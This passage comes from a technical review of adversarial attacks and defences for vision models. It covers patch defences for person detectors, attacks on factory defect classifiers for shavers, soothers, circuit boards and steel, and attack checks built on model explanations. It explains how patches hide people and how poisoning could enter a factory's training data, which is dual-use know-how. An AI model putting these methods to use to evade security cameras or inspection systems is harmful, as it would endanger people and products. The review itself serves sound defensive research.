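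Clipping everywhere may also suppress strong signals from ordinary objects. Adversarial patch-feature energy (APE), from 2022, first looks for outlying features at several levels of the network to locate the patch. It then clips the outliers in the first layer, but only within that region. Zhang and colleagues list APE among the few defences whose inventors tested them on physical patches.

### Training against attacks

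Adversarial training changes the detector itself. It looks for model parameters θ that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change to each training image:

minimise over θ: average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

This makes a detector resistant to the changes δ allows. Zhang and colleagues used detectors trained with ε = 4/255, which lets each pixel change by less than 2% of the brightness range. A patch changes far fewer pixels, but it can turn each of them from black to white.

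In the linear model from the first section, which has 10,000 pixels and weights averaging 0.01 in size, changing every pixel by 4/255 shifts the score by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 1.6. A patch covering a tenth of the image, on a mid-grey background, can change 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each and shift the score by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5. A model that withstands every change of up to 4/255 per pixel may never have been exposed to anything like the patch.

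An obvious defence is to train the detector on images containing adversarial patches. Liu and colleagues seem to have done this for the adversarial training in their comparison, since the attack they trained on could change a pixel's brightness by any amount. The training raised the detector's score by 4.2 points under attack but lowered it by 8.8 on clean images. They acknowledged that longer training might have helped, but each pass through the COCO dataset took about 32 hours on ten graphics processors. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still knew of no adversarial training method designed specifically to protect object detectors from physical attacks.

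The universal defensive frame (UDF), from 2022, applies a similar idea to the image instead of the model. The defender surrounds the image with a patterned border and trains the border together with an attacking patch. The patch is trained to hide people despite the frame, while the frame is trained to make them detectable again. The same finished frame is used for every image. It works because pixels far from an object can affect whether a detector finds it, a weakness that attackers also exploit. UDF was designed for person detectors and, like APE, was tested on physical patches. During joint training, the patch is repeatedly adjusted to counter the frame, but the finished frame must still withstand new patches that an attacker trains against it.

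### Guarantees against a small patch

None of these methods can rule out a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a specified kind will succeed on certain inputs, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first such defence for object detectors against patches that hide objects.

Their system runs an ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4, alongside a second model that produces an objectness map, which marks where the image seems to contain an object of any kind. If the map shows an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert because a patch may have hidden something.

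The proof depends on the second model being hard to fool. In ResNet-50, a common image network, a single feature can depend on an area of 483 × 483 pixels, so a small patch may influence features across the entire image. Xiang and Mittal used BagNet, in which each feature depends on only 33 × 33 pixels. Neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart. The number of features in a row that a patch can touch is therefore at most

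⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ = ⌈(32 + 33 − 1)/8⌉ = 8

where p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the area each feature depends on, and s is the spacing. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels can corrupt up to 8 × 8 = 64 features. An image of 416 × 416 pixels has 48 × 48 = 2,304 of them, so more than 97% are out of its reach.

Each feature gives a score for every class of object, and the system sets negative scores to zero. The patch can therefore erase the evidence at the positions it touches but cannot subtract from the evidence elsewhere. A window of 8 × 8 features then slides over the image and adds up the scores, and the map keeps only positions with a high total.

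DetectorGuard next erases from the map everything that lies inside one of the ordinary detector's boxes. If a large enough cluster remains, it raises the alert. If the detector draws a box where the map is empty, the system simply accepts the box, because BagNet misses many real objects. This lets a fairly inaccurate model protect an accurate one. (Xiang and Mittal call the comparison "objectness explaining", but it does not involve an explanation map.)

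To certify an object in a test image, they take each possible patch position, set all the scores the patch could affect to zero, and check whether a cluster remains inside the object's true box. If a cluster remains for every position, and the detector finds the object in the clean image, the system is guaranteed to either detect at least part of the object or raise an alert, whatever the patch looks like. Certification requires the true box, which a camera in use does not have, so an operator would know the share of certified objects in a test set, but not whether the guarantee covers a particular person on camera.

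That share is small. The table shows the percentage of objects that Xiang and Mittal could certify with YOLOv4 against one 32 × 32 pixel patch, which covers about 0.6% of the image. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain everyday objects, and KITTI contains street scenes.

| Dataset | Patch far from the object | Patch nearby | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| MS COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
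| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

The last column applies to someone holding up a piece of cardboard. The percentages are minimums, since the detector may still find an uncertified object under many attacks. They also include many tiny objects. In COCO, 44.5% of objects are smaller than the patch, and no method could be expected to find an object that the patch hides completely. But the assumed patch is also small. The sides of the Thys patch are a fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's box, so they exceed the assumed 32 pixels once that diagonal is longer than 160 pixels. The figures combine all types of object, so they don't measure how well the system protects the detection of people.

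The guarantee lowers accuracy only slightly, with YOLOv4's AP on PASCAL VOC falling from 92.9 to 92.4. Processing time per image roughly doubles on one graphics processor, from 54 to 103 milliseconds, but hardly changes if the two models run on separate processors. False alerts could be a bigger problem for a security camera. With YOLOv4 set to find 80% of the objects, the system raised an alert on 4% of the clean images in PASCAL VOC. At one frame per second, the same rate would mean 144 false alerts an hour.

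The main results assume a single patch. Xiang and Mittal also tested two patches of 32 × 32 pixels on 50 images, using a hypothetical detector that makes no errors on clean images. The share of certified objects fell from 8.7% to 3.1% when the patches were on the object, and stayed at 27.3% when they were far away. The test covered only a sixteenth of the possible pairs of positions, because there are more than ten billion.

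ObjectSeeker, which Xiang, Mittal and two colleagues released in 2022, does not need the second model. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, makes a copy for each line with everything on one side blanked out, and runs an ordinary detector on each copy. If a copy hides the whole patch but shows enough of the person, the detector can find the person without interference from the patch. The defender does not need to know the patch's size or shape. ObjectSeeker certified more objects than DetectorGuard on general datasets.

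This defence assumes that there is only one patch. If there is a patch on each side of a person, a line that removes both patches may also remove the person. A patterned shirt and trousers cause the same problem, because any line that removes the pattern also removes most of the wearer.

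## Attacks and defences on factory defect classifiers, 2022–2026

Tests on defect classifiers have mostly used attacks that alter the whole image, such as FGSM and PGD, because an attacker with access to a production line's image files can change every pixel. Most defences for person detectors look for a patch covering a limited part of the frame, but these attacks may leave no patch to find. Most defences tested on defect classifiers therefore clean the whole image or retrain the classifier. Much of this work comes from STAR, an EU-funded research project, and one of its industrial partners, a Philips factory in Drachten, the Netherlands.

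### Inspecting shavers in Drachten

*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a factory that makes shavers, baby bottles and soothers, among other things, inspects the logos printed on its products. After applying a logo, the printer triggers a camera. Lamps and a reflecting box keep the light constant, so pictures of different products look alike. A neural network on a server in the factory classifies each picture, and the product either continues to assembly or goes to waste. Staff train the network on a separate server, using images they collected by hand, then copy it across.

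Anastasiou and colleagues assumed that an attacker could break into the camera or either server. Adversarial examples are most useful to an attacker who controls only the camera and cannot overwrite the inspection result.

The researchers had two sets of images. One shows a decorative shaver part, with 203 good examples, 198 with flow lines (streaks in the plastic) and 191 with marks. The other shows printed logos, with 2,700 good examples, 244 printed double and 620 interrupted.

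### An attack check for shaver parts

In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) proposed two layers of models for the factory, an attack check followed by the ordinary defect classifier. They tested only the attack check and did not report how often the attacked images would have fooled the classifier.

They used 1,194 images of the decorative shaver part, some of them attacked with PGD, and described each image in three ways. The first was an embedding, a list of numbers from inside ResNet-18, a network already trained on other pictures. The second was a histogram, which counts the pixels at each of 256 grey levels. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the image and a plain white picture, which is a single number. They repeated the tests on two narrow strips cut from each image.

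Two of the four models tested, CatBoost (which combines many decision trees) and logistic regression, learned from images labelled "attacked" or "not attacked". The other two, K-means and DBSCAN, grouped the images without using the labels. K-means divides images into a chosen number of groups, here two. DBSCAN finds the number of groups itself by joining images that lie close together in areas with at least ten images within a set distance, and it labels the rest as noise.

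The table shows DBSCAN's results on whole images. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the grouping matches the true labels, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

| Features | Groups found | Images labelled noise | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 3 | 1,010 | 0.071 |
| Histograms | 1 | 621 | 0.902 |
| SSIM | 2 | 1 | 0.998 |

With SSIM, DBSCAN misplaced at most one image, and on one of the strips it misplaced none. Rožanec and colleagues considered this the only promising result, and rejected histograms because DBSCAN found just one group. But their figures show that DBSCAN also largely separated clean images from attacked ones when it used histograms. It labelled 621 images, about half of the set, as "noise", and an index of 0.902 means that nearly all of these were of one kind, either clean or attacked, and nearly all of the grouped images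 were of the other.

The scores of the two supervised models are harder to believe. The paper measures discriminative power as

DP = 2 · |0.5 − AUROC|

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because of the absolute value, an AUROC of 0 also gives a DP of 1. This suits k-means, which numbers its groups arbitrarily, so that "group 1" may be the attacked images or the clean ones. K-means scored 1.0000 with every kind of feature. CatBoost and logistic regression never scored above 0.0228, which puts their AUROC between 0.489 and 0.511.

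Rožanec and colleagues took this as a real weakness of the supervised models, but it conflicts with the DBSCAN result. SSIM reduces each image to a single number, and DBSCAN found two well-separated groups of these numbers, each containing only one kind of image. A cut-off between the groups would sort the images almost perfectly. Logistic regression on one number chooses such a cut-off, so its DP should have been close to 1. The evaluation probably contained a mistake, such as comparing the predictions with labels in a different order. The table may instead give the supervised models' distance from a perfect score. In either case, the experiment is not evidence that detecting attacks works better without labels.

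The success of SSIM has a simpler explanation, which is the strength of the attack. Rožanec and colleagues acknowledge that people could easily see the difference between attacked and clean images. SSIM compares two images in small windows by their brightness, contrast and pattern. A white picture has no contrast or pattern, so for each window the standard formula reduces to

SSIM = (2μ + c₁)/(μ² + 1 + c₁) × c₂/(σ² + c₂)

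Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the brightness in the window, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. The second factor falls quickly as a surface becomes rougher, so the comparison with white mainly measures roughness.

A smooth grey area with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.01 has an SSIM of 0.72. Anastasiou and colleagues list ε = 0.3 as their PGD setting. If an attack of that strength makes half the pixels brighter by 0.3 and half darker by 0.3, σ² rises to about 0.09 and SSIM drops to 0.008. Changes of 2/255, as in the first section's example, would lower SSIM only to 0.68. A clean part with a slightly rougher surface (σ = 0.013) would score 0.67, so by SSIM the subtle attack would look like ordinary variation in the plastic.

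DBSCAN would not have separated the subtle attack either. Rožanec and colleagues set its distance threshold to 0.3. If they applied this to the raw SSIM values, groups had to be more than 0.3 apart to stay separate, and the subtle attack in the example changes an image's SSIM by 0.04. They used the same threshold for the embeddings, which consist of many numbers and usually lie farther apart. This may be why DBSCAN labelled most of those images as noise while k-means sorted them perfectly.

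The test also used only one attack. The paper's reference for PGD describes a universal version, which adds the same pattern to every image. If Rožanec and colleagues used that version, the shared pattern would have made the attacked images even easier to group. DBSCAN also clustered the whole collection at once. On a production line, images arrive one by one, and there would be no similar images to group with a single attacked image. DBSCAN would label it as noise, which could set off an alarm, but a new type of defect or a dirty lens could set off the same alarm.

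### Attacks and defences in pairs

Besides checking for attacks, a factory can try to undo them or train a classifier to withstand them. Anastasiou and colleagues compared these options on the shaver parts and logos, using ten attacks. The project then ran a similar trial on soothers, which *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes as the project's most challenging. The images show the upper part of a baby's soother, where a missed defect could harm a child.

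They tested four attacks. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest boundary between classes and stops once the label changes, and NewtonFool, which gradually lowers the model's confidence in its current answer. They paired each attack with five defences, four of which process the image before the classifier receives it:

- Feature squeezing reduces the number of brightness levels.
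- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
- Total variation minimisation rebuilds the image from a random sample of its pixels, keeping it as smooth as possible.

The fifth defence was adversarial training.

Before the attacks, the classifiers were 93% to 98% accurate. DeepFool, FGSM and PGD each brought accuracy below 30%, while NewtonFool lowered it only to 84%. Against DeepFool, feature squeezing, JPEG compression and spatial smoothing all restored accuracy to 98%, but total variation minimisation failed. All four failed against FGSM and PGD. Adversarial training was the only defence that worked consistently against the different attacks, though Rožanec and colleagues give its accuracies only in a bar chart.

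DeepFool's images are easy to repair because they lie just beyond the decision boundary, so almost any small disturbance can push them back. In the settings that Anastasiou and colleagues list, DeepFool overshoots the boundary by a millionth of the total change. They also set feature squeezing to 8 bits, which keeps all 256 levels of an ordinary image file and so does little more than round the values. If the soother trial used the same settings, rounding alone defeated DeepFool.

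PGD with ε = 0.3 can change a pixel by about 77 of the 256 levels, which is too much for light smoothing to reverse. The listed setting for FGSM is ε = 1.0, which would turn every affected pixel fully black or white and erase the picture of the product, so no cleaning method could recover the defect. But the paper describes its FGSM examples as only slightly altered, so the researchers may have used a lower value for those.

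Adversarial training has an advantage over cleaning because the classifier can learn what a particular attack does to an image. FGSM, however, changes each pixel in a direction that depends on the label used to calculate the loss, so the pattern of changes can reveal the correct label. In this case the classifier may have learned to use that pattern instead of the product's appearance, a problem known as label leaking. Neither paper describes a test for label leaking.

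The trials were also easier for the retrained classifier because the researchers calculated the attacks against the original classifier and used those images to compare the defences. The retrained model therefore faced a transfer attack, and the other defences faced attacks that took no account of them. An attacker who obtained the retrained model from the factory server could calculate a new white-box attack on it. White-box attacks did more damage than transfer attacks to the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the same way.

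The other defences performed differently from one product to the next. Total variation minimisation was the best of the four on the printed logos when the network chose between two classes, but it was the only one to fail against DeepFool on soothers. Anastasiou and colleagues concluded that each dataset and attack may need its own defence, with adversarial training as the best single choice. On the logos, however, adversarial training made the classifier slightly less accurate under NewtonFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks (another family that looks for small changes), which had done no damage to the undefended classifier.

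Even when adversarial training works, it doesn't tell the factory that someone is tampering with its images. Anastasiou and colleagues therefore also trained what they called a multiclass discriminator, which combines the attack check and the defect classifier in one model. For the shaver part it has six classes: good, flow lines and marks, each in a clean and an attacked version. It recognised PGD images well but did not recover accuracy after NewtonFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks. Each experiment used a single attack for both training and testing, so the results give no indication of how the model would handle an unfamiliar one. (A separate STAR study, by Makridis and colleagues, looked for attacks in a model's explanations instead.)

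Accuracy is also a poor measure of a factory's potential losses, because it doesn't distinguish escapes from false rejects. Of the 3,564 logo images, 864 show a defect. If an attack made the classifier pass all 864 but it still classified every good product correctly, accuracy would be 2,700 / 3,564, or 76%. That is a smaller drop than most of the attacks caused on soothers, even though the classifier would catch no defective logos. Neither trial reports the two kinds of error separately, and none of the attacks was designed specifically to make defective products pass.

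### Filtering circuit-board images

*SHIELD-PCB* (Ghosh, Roy and colleagues, 2024) combined adversarial training with a check for attacks on images of circuit boards. The researchers trained a small network to recognise 20 types of component, such as capacitors, resistors and connectors, used FGSM to produce attacked versions of the training images, and then trained the network alternately on clean and attacked images.

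The attack check is an isolation forest, which learns only from clean images. It takes the features that the inspection network calculates for each image and repeatedly splits the images at random values of these features until each one is alone. An unusual image usually needs fewer splits. The standard score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the image and c is the number expected for a random sample of the same size. For a sample of 256 images, c is about 10.2. An image that takes 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. The system discards images that the forest finds too unusual and passes the others to the retrained network.

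This check needs no examples of attacks, so in principle it could detect new kinds. However, it relies on features from the network that the attacker is trying to manipulate. An adaptive attacker could try to cause a wrong component label while keeping the features close to those of clean images. Ghosh and colleagues tested only FGSM, not an adaptive attack.

Ghosh and colleagues report high precision and recall for most component types, but their evaluation gives little evidence of how well the filter works. They removed the images it flagged from the test set and measured the network's performance on the rest. Suppose a network classifies 60 of 100 images correctly, and the filter removes 30 of the 40 it misclassifies. Accuracy rises from 60% to 86%, although the network still classifies only 60 images correctly. A factory would still have to decide what to do with the 30 discarded images.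 The paper gives no figures for how many attacked images the filter missed or how many clean ones it removed, and it does not compare accuracy with and without the defences. Ghosh and colleagues describe the filter as at an early stage and the model as still open to more sophisticated attacks.

The task, recognising components, is also narrower than defect inspection. It can reveal that a board has the wrong part, which is one of the checks in DarwinAI's system, but it doesn't find cracked solder or a crooked chip. The images came from an existing research dataset, PCB WACV 2019, and the paper doesn't describe a trial on a working line.

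### Steel, and attacks on the training data

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, trained a network to classify six types of surface defect in NEU-DET, a public collection of steel images. They tested it on artificially degraded images but not on attacks. Mild degradation lowered its accuracy from 99.3% to 87.8%, and stronger degradation lowered it to below 40%, so a sharp fall in accuracy is not a reliable sign of an attack.

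The system sends an image to a person if the network's confidence is below 0.90, or if its two most likely answers are less than 0.10 apart. On the clean test images, both of the network's errors went to a person, but so did 88% of all images. This rule should catch a DeepFool image, because DeepFool stops near the decision boundary, where the top two answers are almost tied. It offers less protection against PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the label has changed and can leave the network confident in a wrong answer.

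A confident error about the type of defect could be enough to cause an escape. The system accepts steel with scratches, which it treats as minor, and rejects steel with the defect called "patches". An attacker who could make the system classify patches as scratches would get the steel accepted without hiding the defect.

Attackers can also use data poisoning, which corrupts the training images or labels so that the finished model makes mistakes. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) studies this threat and calls it the most concerning security risk that machine learning poses to the industry. The factory in Drachten has an obvious point of entry, since staff collect the training images by hand and keep them on a separate server. Anastasiou and colleagues listed poisoning as a threat, but their ten attacks all alter images after training.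 Cleaning an image at the inspection station would not repair a model already trained on corrupted data.

None of the tests on shavers, soothers or circuit boards altered a physical product. In some ways, a physical attack should be easier in a factory than against a security camera, because the product sits at a known distance under constant light, so a printed pattern would look much the same in every picture. But on a part that must have no marks, the pattern would itself be a defect. A circuit board already carries printed text and symbols, so it might hide the pattern better.

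## Looking for attacks in a model's explanations, 2019–2026

The attack checks on shaver parts and circuit boards relied on signs of tampering in the image or in a network's internal features. Another kind measures how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output. An attacked photograph of a scratched part may get the label "good" with an ordinary confidence score, while most of the evidence for that label comes from places that contribute little in photographs of good parts. Ko and Lim (2021) based a check on this effect in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, after observing that a change too small for people to notice can drastically alter a model's explanation.

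Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, suggested why a model's explanations can reveal an attack. A classifier learns some robust features, such as the wheels of a car, and some fragile ones, which predict the label well but can be reversed by a small change to the pixels. An attack limited to small pixel changes mostly affects the fragile features, so an attacked image should contain an unusual mixture of the two. In their example, PGD changes the label of a car to "cat", and the explanation keeps two of the five strong bands typical of cars and gains part of a pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues called this interpretation speculative, but a check can work even if it is wrong, as long as the mixture in the explanation looks unusual.

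### What an explanation map measures

The simplest explanation map is gradient saliency:

φ(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

S_c is the model's score for the class it has chosen. The map is a gradient like the one FGSM uses, but it shows how each pixel affects this score instead of the loss.

In the linear model from the first section, the gradient for each pixel is the pixel's weight, so the saliency map would be the same for every image and couldn't reveal an attack. Gradient saliency can expose an attack on a deep network only because the network isn't linear, so its gradient changes from one image to the next.

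Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Grad-CAM produces smoother ones from the network's last convolutional layer. This layer contains a set of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in feature map hₖ, which gives that map a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values:

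map = max(0, Σ αₖ hₖ)

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position where the patterns have strengths of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position with strengths of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to 0. The resulting map is coarse because ResNet-18 reduces an image of 224 × 224 pixels to 7 × 7 positions, each covering a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Software then enlarges the map to fit the image.

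LIME identifies which regions of an image support the label by hiding different combinations of them and recording how the output changes. It does not use gradients.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a payout among the players who contributed to it. Here the payout is the model's score and the players are the features. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the features could be introduced.

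Take a classifier with two features, A for an even surface and B for a clean outline. It gives a "good" score of 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. If A comes first it adds 0.4, and if it comes second it adds 0.6, so

φ_A = ½ [(0.5 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.3)] = 0.5
φ_B = ½ [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.3

The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. An attacked image of a scratched part might also score 0.1 with neither feature and 0.9 with both, but 0.2 with A alone and 0.7 with B alone. Its Shapley values would then be 0.15 for A and 0.65 for B. The label and the score are the same as before, but the surface now contributes very little.

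With 64 features there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion, so SHAP software usually uses approximations or shortcuts. Fidel and colleagues used DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP for deep networks.

### From a map to an alarm

The defender first calculates maps for a set of trusted images and groups the maps by the label the model gave each image, because the evidence for "good" normally looks different from the evidence for "scratched". The defender then learns what the maps for each label usually look like. In the example above, the surface might contribute 0.5 on average to a "good" label, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

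For each new image, the check calculates a map and measures how far the map is from normal for that label. The attacked image's contribution of 0.15 is more than four standard deviations below the average. The check raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. If a defender sets the threshold so that 1% of a fresh batch of clean images exceed it, the false-alarm rate should be about 1%, but only while the line keeps producing similar images.

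An explanation map often doesn't show where the attacker changed the image. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) gives an example in which the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM and LIME did not match the altered pixels, and argues that neither method reliably represents what drives a network's output. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) attacked only certain regions of an image and tested whether explanations could find them. LIME did better than gradient saliency and one of its variants. An unreliable map is a poor guide to what the attacker did, but it can still help detect an attack if its errors on attacked images differ from those on clean ones.

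### Tests on digits and thumbnails

Fidel and colleagues tested SHAP on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the two collections of small images that Mądry and colleagues had used. They applied it to the neurons in the layer just before the output rather than the pixels. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 of these neurons and ten classes, so each image gets a "signature" of 640 numbers, one for each neuron's contribution to each class's score. They then trained a small neural network on signatures from clean and attacked images.

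The CIFAR-10 test used 9,339 clean images and 7,995 attacked ones, made with attacks including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The check reached an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To see how it handled unfamiliar attacks, Fidel and colleagues left one attack at a time out of training, then tested the check on that attack. AUROC hardly changed, at 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST.

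That is a better result than most trained checks can show, but the left-out attack was sometimes similar to those used in training. Each combination of an attack method and a way of measuring the size of the change counted as a separate attack. So when one version of PGD was left out, another version could remain in the training set, along with close relatives such as FGSM.

It is also unclear how much SHAP itself contributes. The check calculates all 640 numbers from the outputs of the same 64 neurons, so the signature contains no information beyond those outputs. SHAP may arrange that information in a form that is easier for a small network to learn from. Training the same network on the 64 outputs alone would test this, but Fidel and colleagues compared their method only with published results for other checks, some of which use neuron outputs.

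Ko and Lim wanted a check that needs no attacked images for training. They calculated gradient saliency maps for the MNIST training images and trained one autoencoder for each digit. An autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow layer, here from 784 numbers to 64, and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to rebuild the kind of map it has seen and does badly on others. The check raises an alarm if

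‖φ − g_c(φ)‖² > t_c

where φ is the new map, g_c is the autoencoder for the predicted digit c, and t_c is that digit's threshold. (The squared difference is the usual measure of this error.)

With ε = 0.1, the average AUROC over the ten digits was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD. With ε = 0.05, the averages were above 0.95 for FGSM and 0.97 for PGD. These attacks are strong by the standards of the first section, since a change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 256 brightness levels. The results were worse for smaller changes, and an attack of 2/255 would be smaller still.

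Ko and Lim also compared their detection accuracy with published figures for four other checks, one of which applies noise reduction to the image and doesn't use explanations.

| Attack | Explanation check | Noise reduction |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The explanation check did about as well as the simpler method, and both had an easy task. MNIST digits are white strokes on a plain black background, and the classifier had a single convolutional layer. Ko and Lim criticised SHAP signatures for losing performance on unknown attacks, but Fidel and colleagues found almost no loss in their experiments. Ko and Lim's other criticism, that SHAP signatures take a lot of computation because they need contributions for every class, is stronger.

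A more recent check compares two explanations of the same image. Sim and Song (2025), in *A Generalized Framework for Adversarial Attack Detection and Prevention Using Grad-CAM*, first ask the classifier for a label. An autoencoder then rebuilds the image, and a second classifier labels the rebuilt version. Grad-CAM produces one map for each label, and the check compares the ten strongest pixels in one map with the ten strongest in the other, using the silhouette coefficient:

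s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For each pixel, a is the average distance to the other pixels from the same map, and b is the average distance to the pixels from the other map. If the pixels in each group are about 3 pixels apart and the groups are 60 pixels apart, s is (60 − 3)/60 = 0.95. Sim and Song treat any value of s above 0 as an attack.

If both maps come from the same input image, as their description of the method indicates, the maps are identical whenever the two labels agree. Each pixel then has nine companions in its own group and ten in the other, including its own duplicate at a distance of zero, so the coefficient is always −0.1. The check can therefore raise an alarm only if the rebuilt image gets a different label. Jedi does much the same without an explanation map, by comparing a model's outputs before and after repair.

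Sim and Song tested three networks on CIFAR-10 against five attacks: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and an iterative variant of FGSM. The check averaged 91.0% accuracy with MobileNetV2, 92.5% with VGG16 and 93.0% with ResNet-18. It involves some attack-specific training, because the autoencoder and second classifier were trained on 50,000 clean images and 50,000 attacked with FGSM or PGD.

### Explanations of inspection images

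No published study appears to have tested an explanation-based attack check on attacked images from a production line. The STAR study mentioned in the previous section is on a similar subject, but it is better described as an attempt to strengthen the classifier. In *XAI enhancing cyber defence against adversarial attacks in industrial applications*, Makridis, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2022) used LIME, gradient saliency and Grad-CAM to mask manufacturing images, then attacked the masked images and measured how well the classifier performed. The classifier was most robust on images masked with LIME. Makridis and colleagues also proposed a network that predicts the masked image directly, to make the method fast enough for practical use.

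Makridis and colleagues made the masks before they attacked the images. But an attacker who controls a factory camera would alter the image before the software calculates any mask, so the attack could influence which parts the mask keeps.

Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence Outputs in Deep Learning Models*, checked explanations of inspection images for anomalies to find ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. The images were taken by drones and show power-line insulators. The dataset contains 17,104 individual insulator shells, of which 13,336 are healthy, 1,204 are broken and 2,564 have flashover damage, the marks of an electric arc across the surface. Two networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3 Small, classified the shells with about 91% accuracy.

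For each fault, Floreale and colleagues calculated Grad-CAM maps and trained a method called Deep SAD to place them in a ten-dimensional space. Deep SAD pulls the maps of correctly classified images towards a central point and pushes the maps of known mistakes away from it. When a new map lands too far from the centre, the system sends the image to a person for review. The researchers set the distance threshold to avoid unnecessary reviews, even if that meant missing many mistakes. The table gives averages over five rounds of testing for images that the network had labelled with the fault shown.

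| Network and label | Images sent for review | Reviewed images that were mistakes | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, flashover | 19% | 48% | 33% |
| EfficientNet, broken | 11% | 56% | 24% |
| MobileNet, flashover | 15% | 64% | 33% |
| MobileNet, broken | 15% | 60% | 44% |

If reviewers correct every mistake they see, accuracy on these images rises by 6 to 10 percentage points. The results varied widely between rounds because the test sets were small. In one round, EfficientNet labelled 49 shells as flashover, and 16 of these labels were wrong. The check flagged three images, all mislabelled, and missed the other 13. With a looser threshold, it caught 10 of the 16 mistakes but also flagged 10 correct labels.

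The check examined only images labelled as faulty. It could find a healthy shell labelled "flashover", which is like a false reject, or a confusion between the two faults. It could not find a damaged shell labelled "healthy", which is like an escape and is probably the error an attacker would want. The networks recognised only 69% and 74% of the shells with flashover damage, so there were many missed faults to find.

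An explanation can be unusual for reasons other than an attack. One shell was far from the centre because the network had based a correct flashover label on the shell's printed ID tag. Floreale and colleagues consider this a useful finding, since the network may fail on shells without a tag. In another image, sunlight and poor framing had led the network to a wrong label. An attack check of this type would raise an alarm in all such cases and could not be used to distinguish them from attacks. It would also miss some errors whose explanations look normal. The network mislabelled a healthy shell with a stain that looked like flashover damage, and the explanation map highlighted the stain just as a correct explanation would have highlighted real damage.

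The one industrial study of actual attacks used time series rather than images. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks Using Deep Learning and Features Extracted From Interpretability Methods*, Perales Gomez, Fernandez Maimo and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise attacks from the explanations of an anomaly detector's output. Their data came from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a chemical plant often used as a benchmark, and from a water-treatment system. Their method took about 42.5% less time than adversarial training for the chemical plant and 90% less for the water system.

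Adversarial training also made their anomaly detectors worse. It lowered F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, from 0.929 to 0.707 for the chemical plant and from 0.972 to 0.923 for the water system. A separate check leaves the original model unchanged, which avoids this loss. That advantage should carry over to cameras, but the check itself may not work as well there, because sensor readings follow physical processes and come from a limited number of instruments, while an attacker can alter tens of thousands of pixels in an image.

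### Patches, people and shopping trolleys

Explanations are useful against patches, which concentrate the attack in one place. *Jujutsu* (2021) uses gradient saliency to find patches that fool image classifiers. It averages the saliency maps of several slightly noisy copies of the image to remove some of the speckle, then averages neighbouring pixels so that a solid patch stands out from scattered details. It takes the strongest point as the centre of the suspicious area.

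For person detection, *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM maps for the class "person" often show much higher values on a patch that hides someone than elsewhere in the image. The patch supplies strong evidence for a person even though it makes the detector miss the real one. A patch designed to hide a dog had the same effect on the map for "dog". The paper suggests that a person-hiding patch creates phantom people in front of the real person, an arrangement the detector never saw in training, and treats the high values as a signature of the attack.

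This would fit how Thys and colleagues made their best patch, which was trained to lower the objectness score but not the "person" score. A patch trained to lower both might not leave such a clear signature. A shirt with a large photograph of a face might also produce this signature without being an attack.

*We Can Always Catch You* therefore uses explanation maps in one of the two settings, but no published work appears to have tested the same check on both inspection images and security footage. Results from one would be hard to apply to the other, because a patch on a person creates a bright spot in the map, whereas an attack on a whole inspection image may change the whole map slightly.

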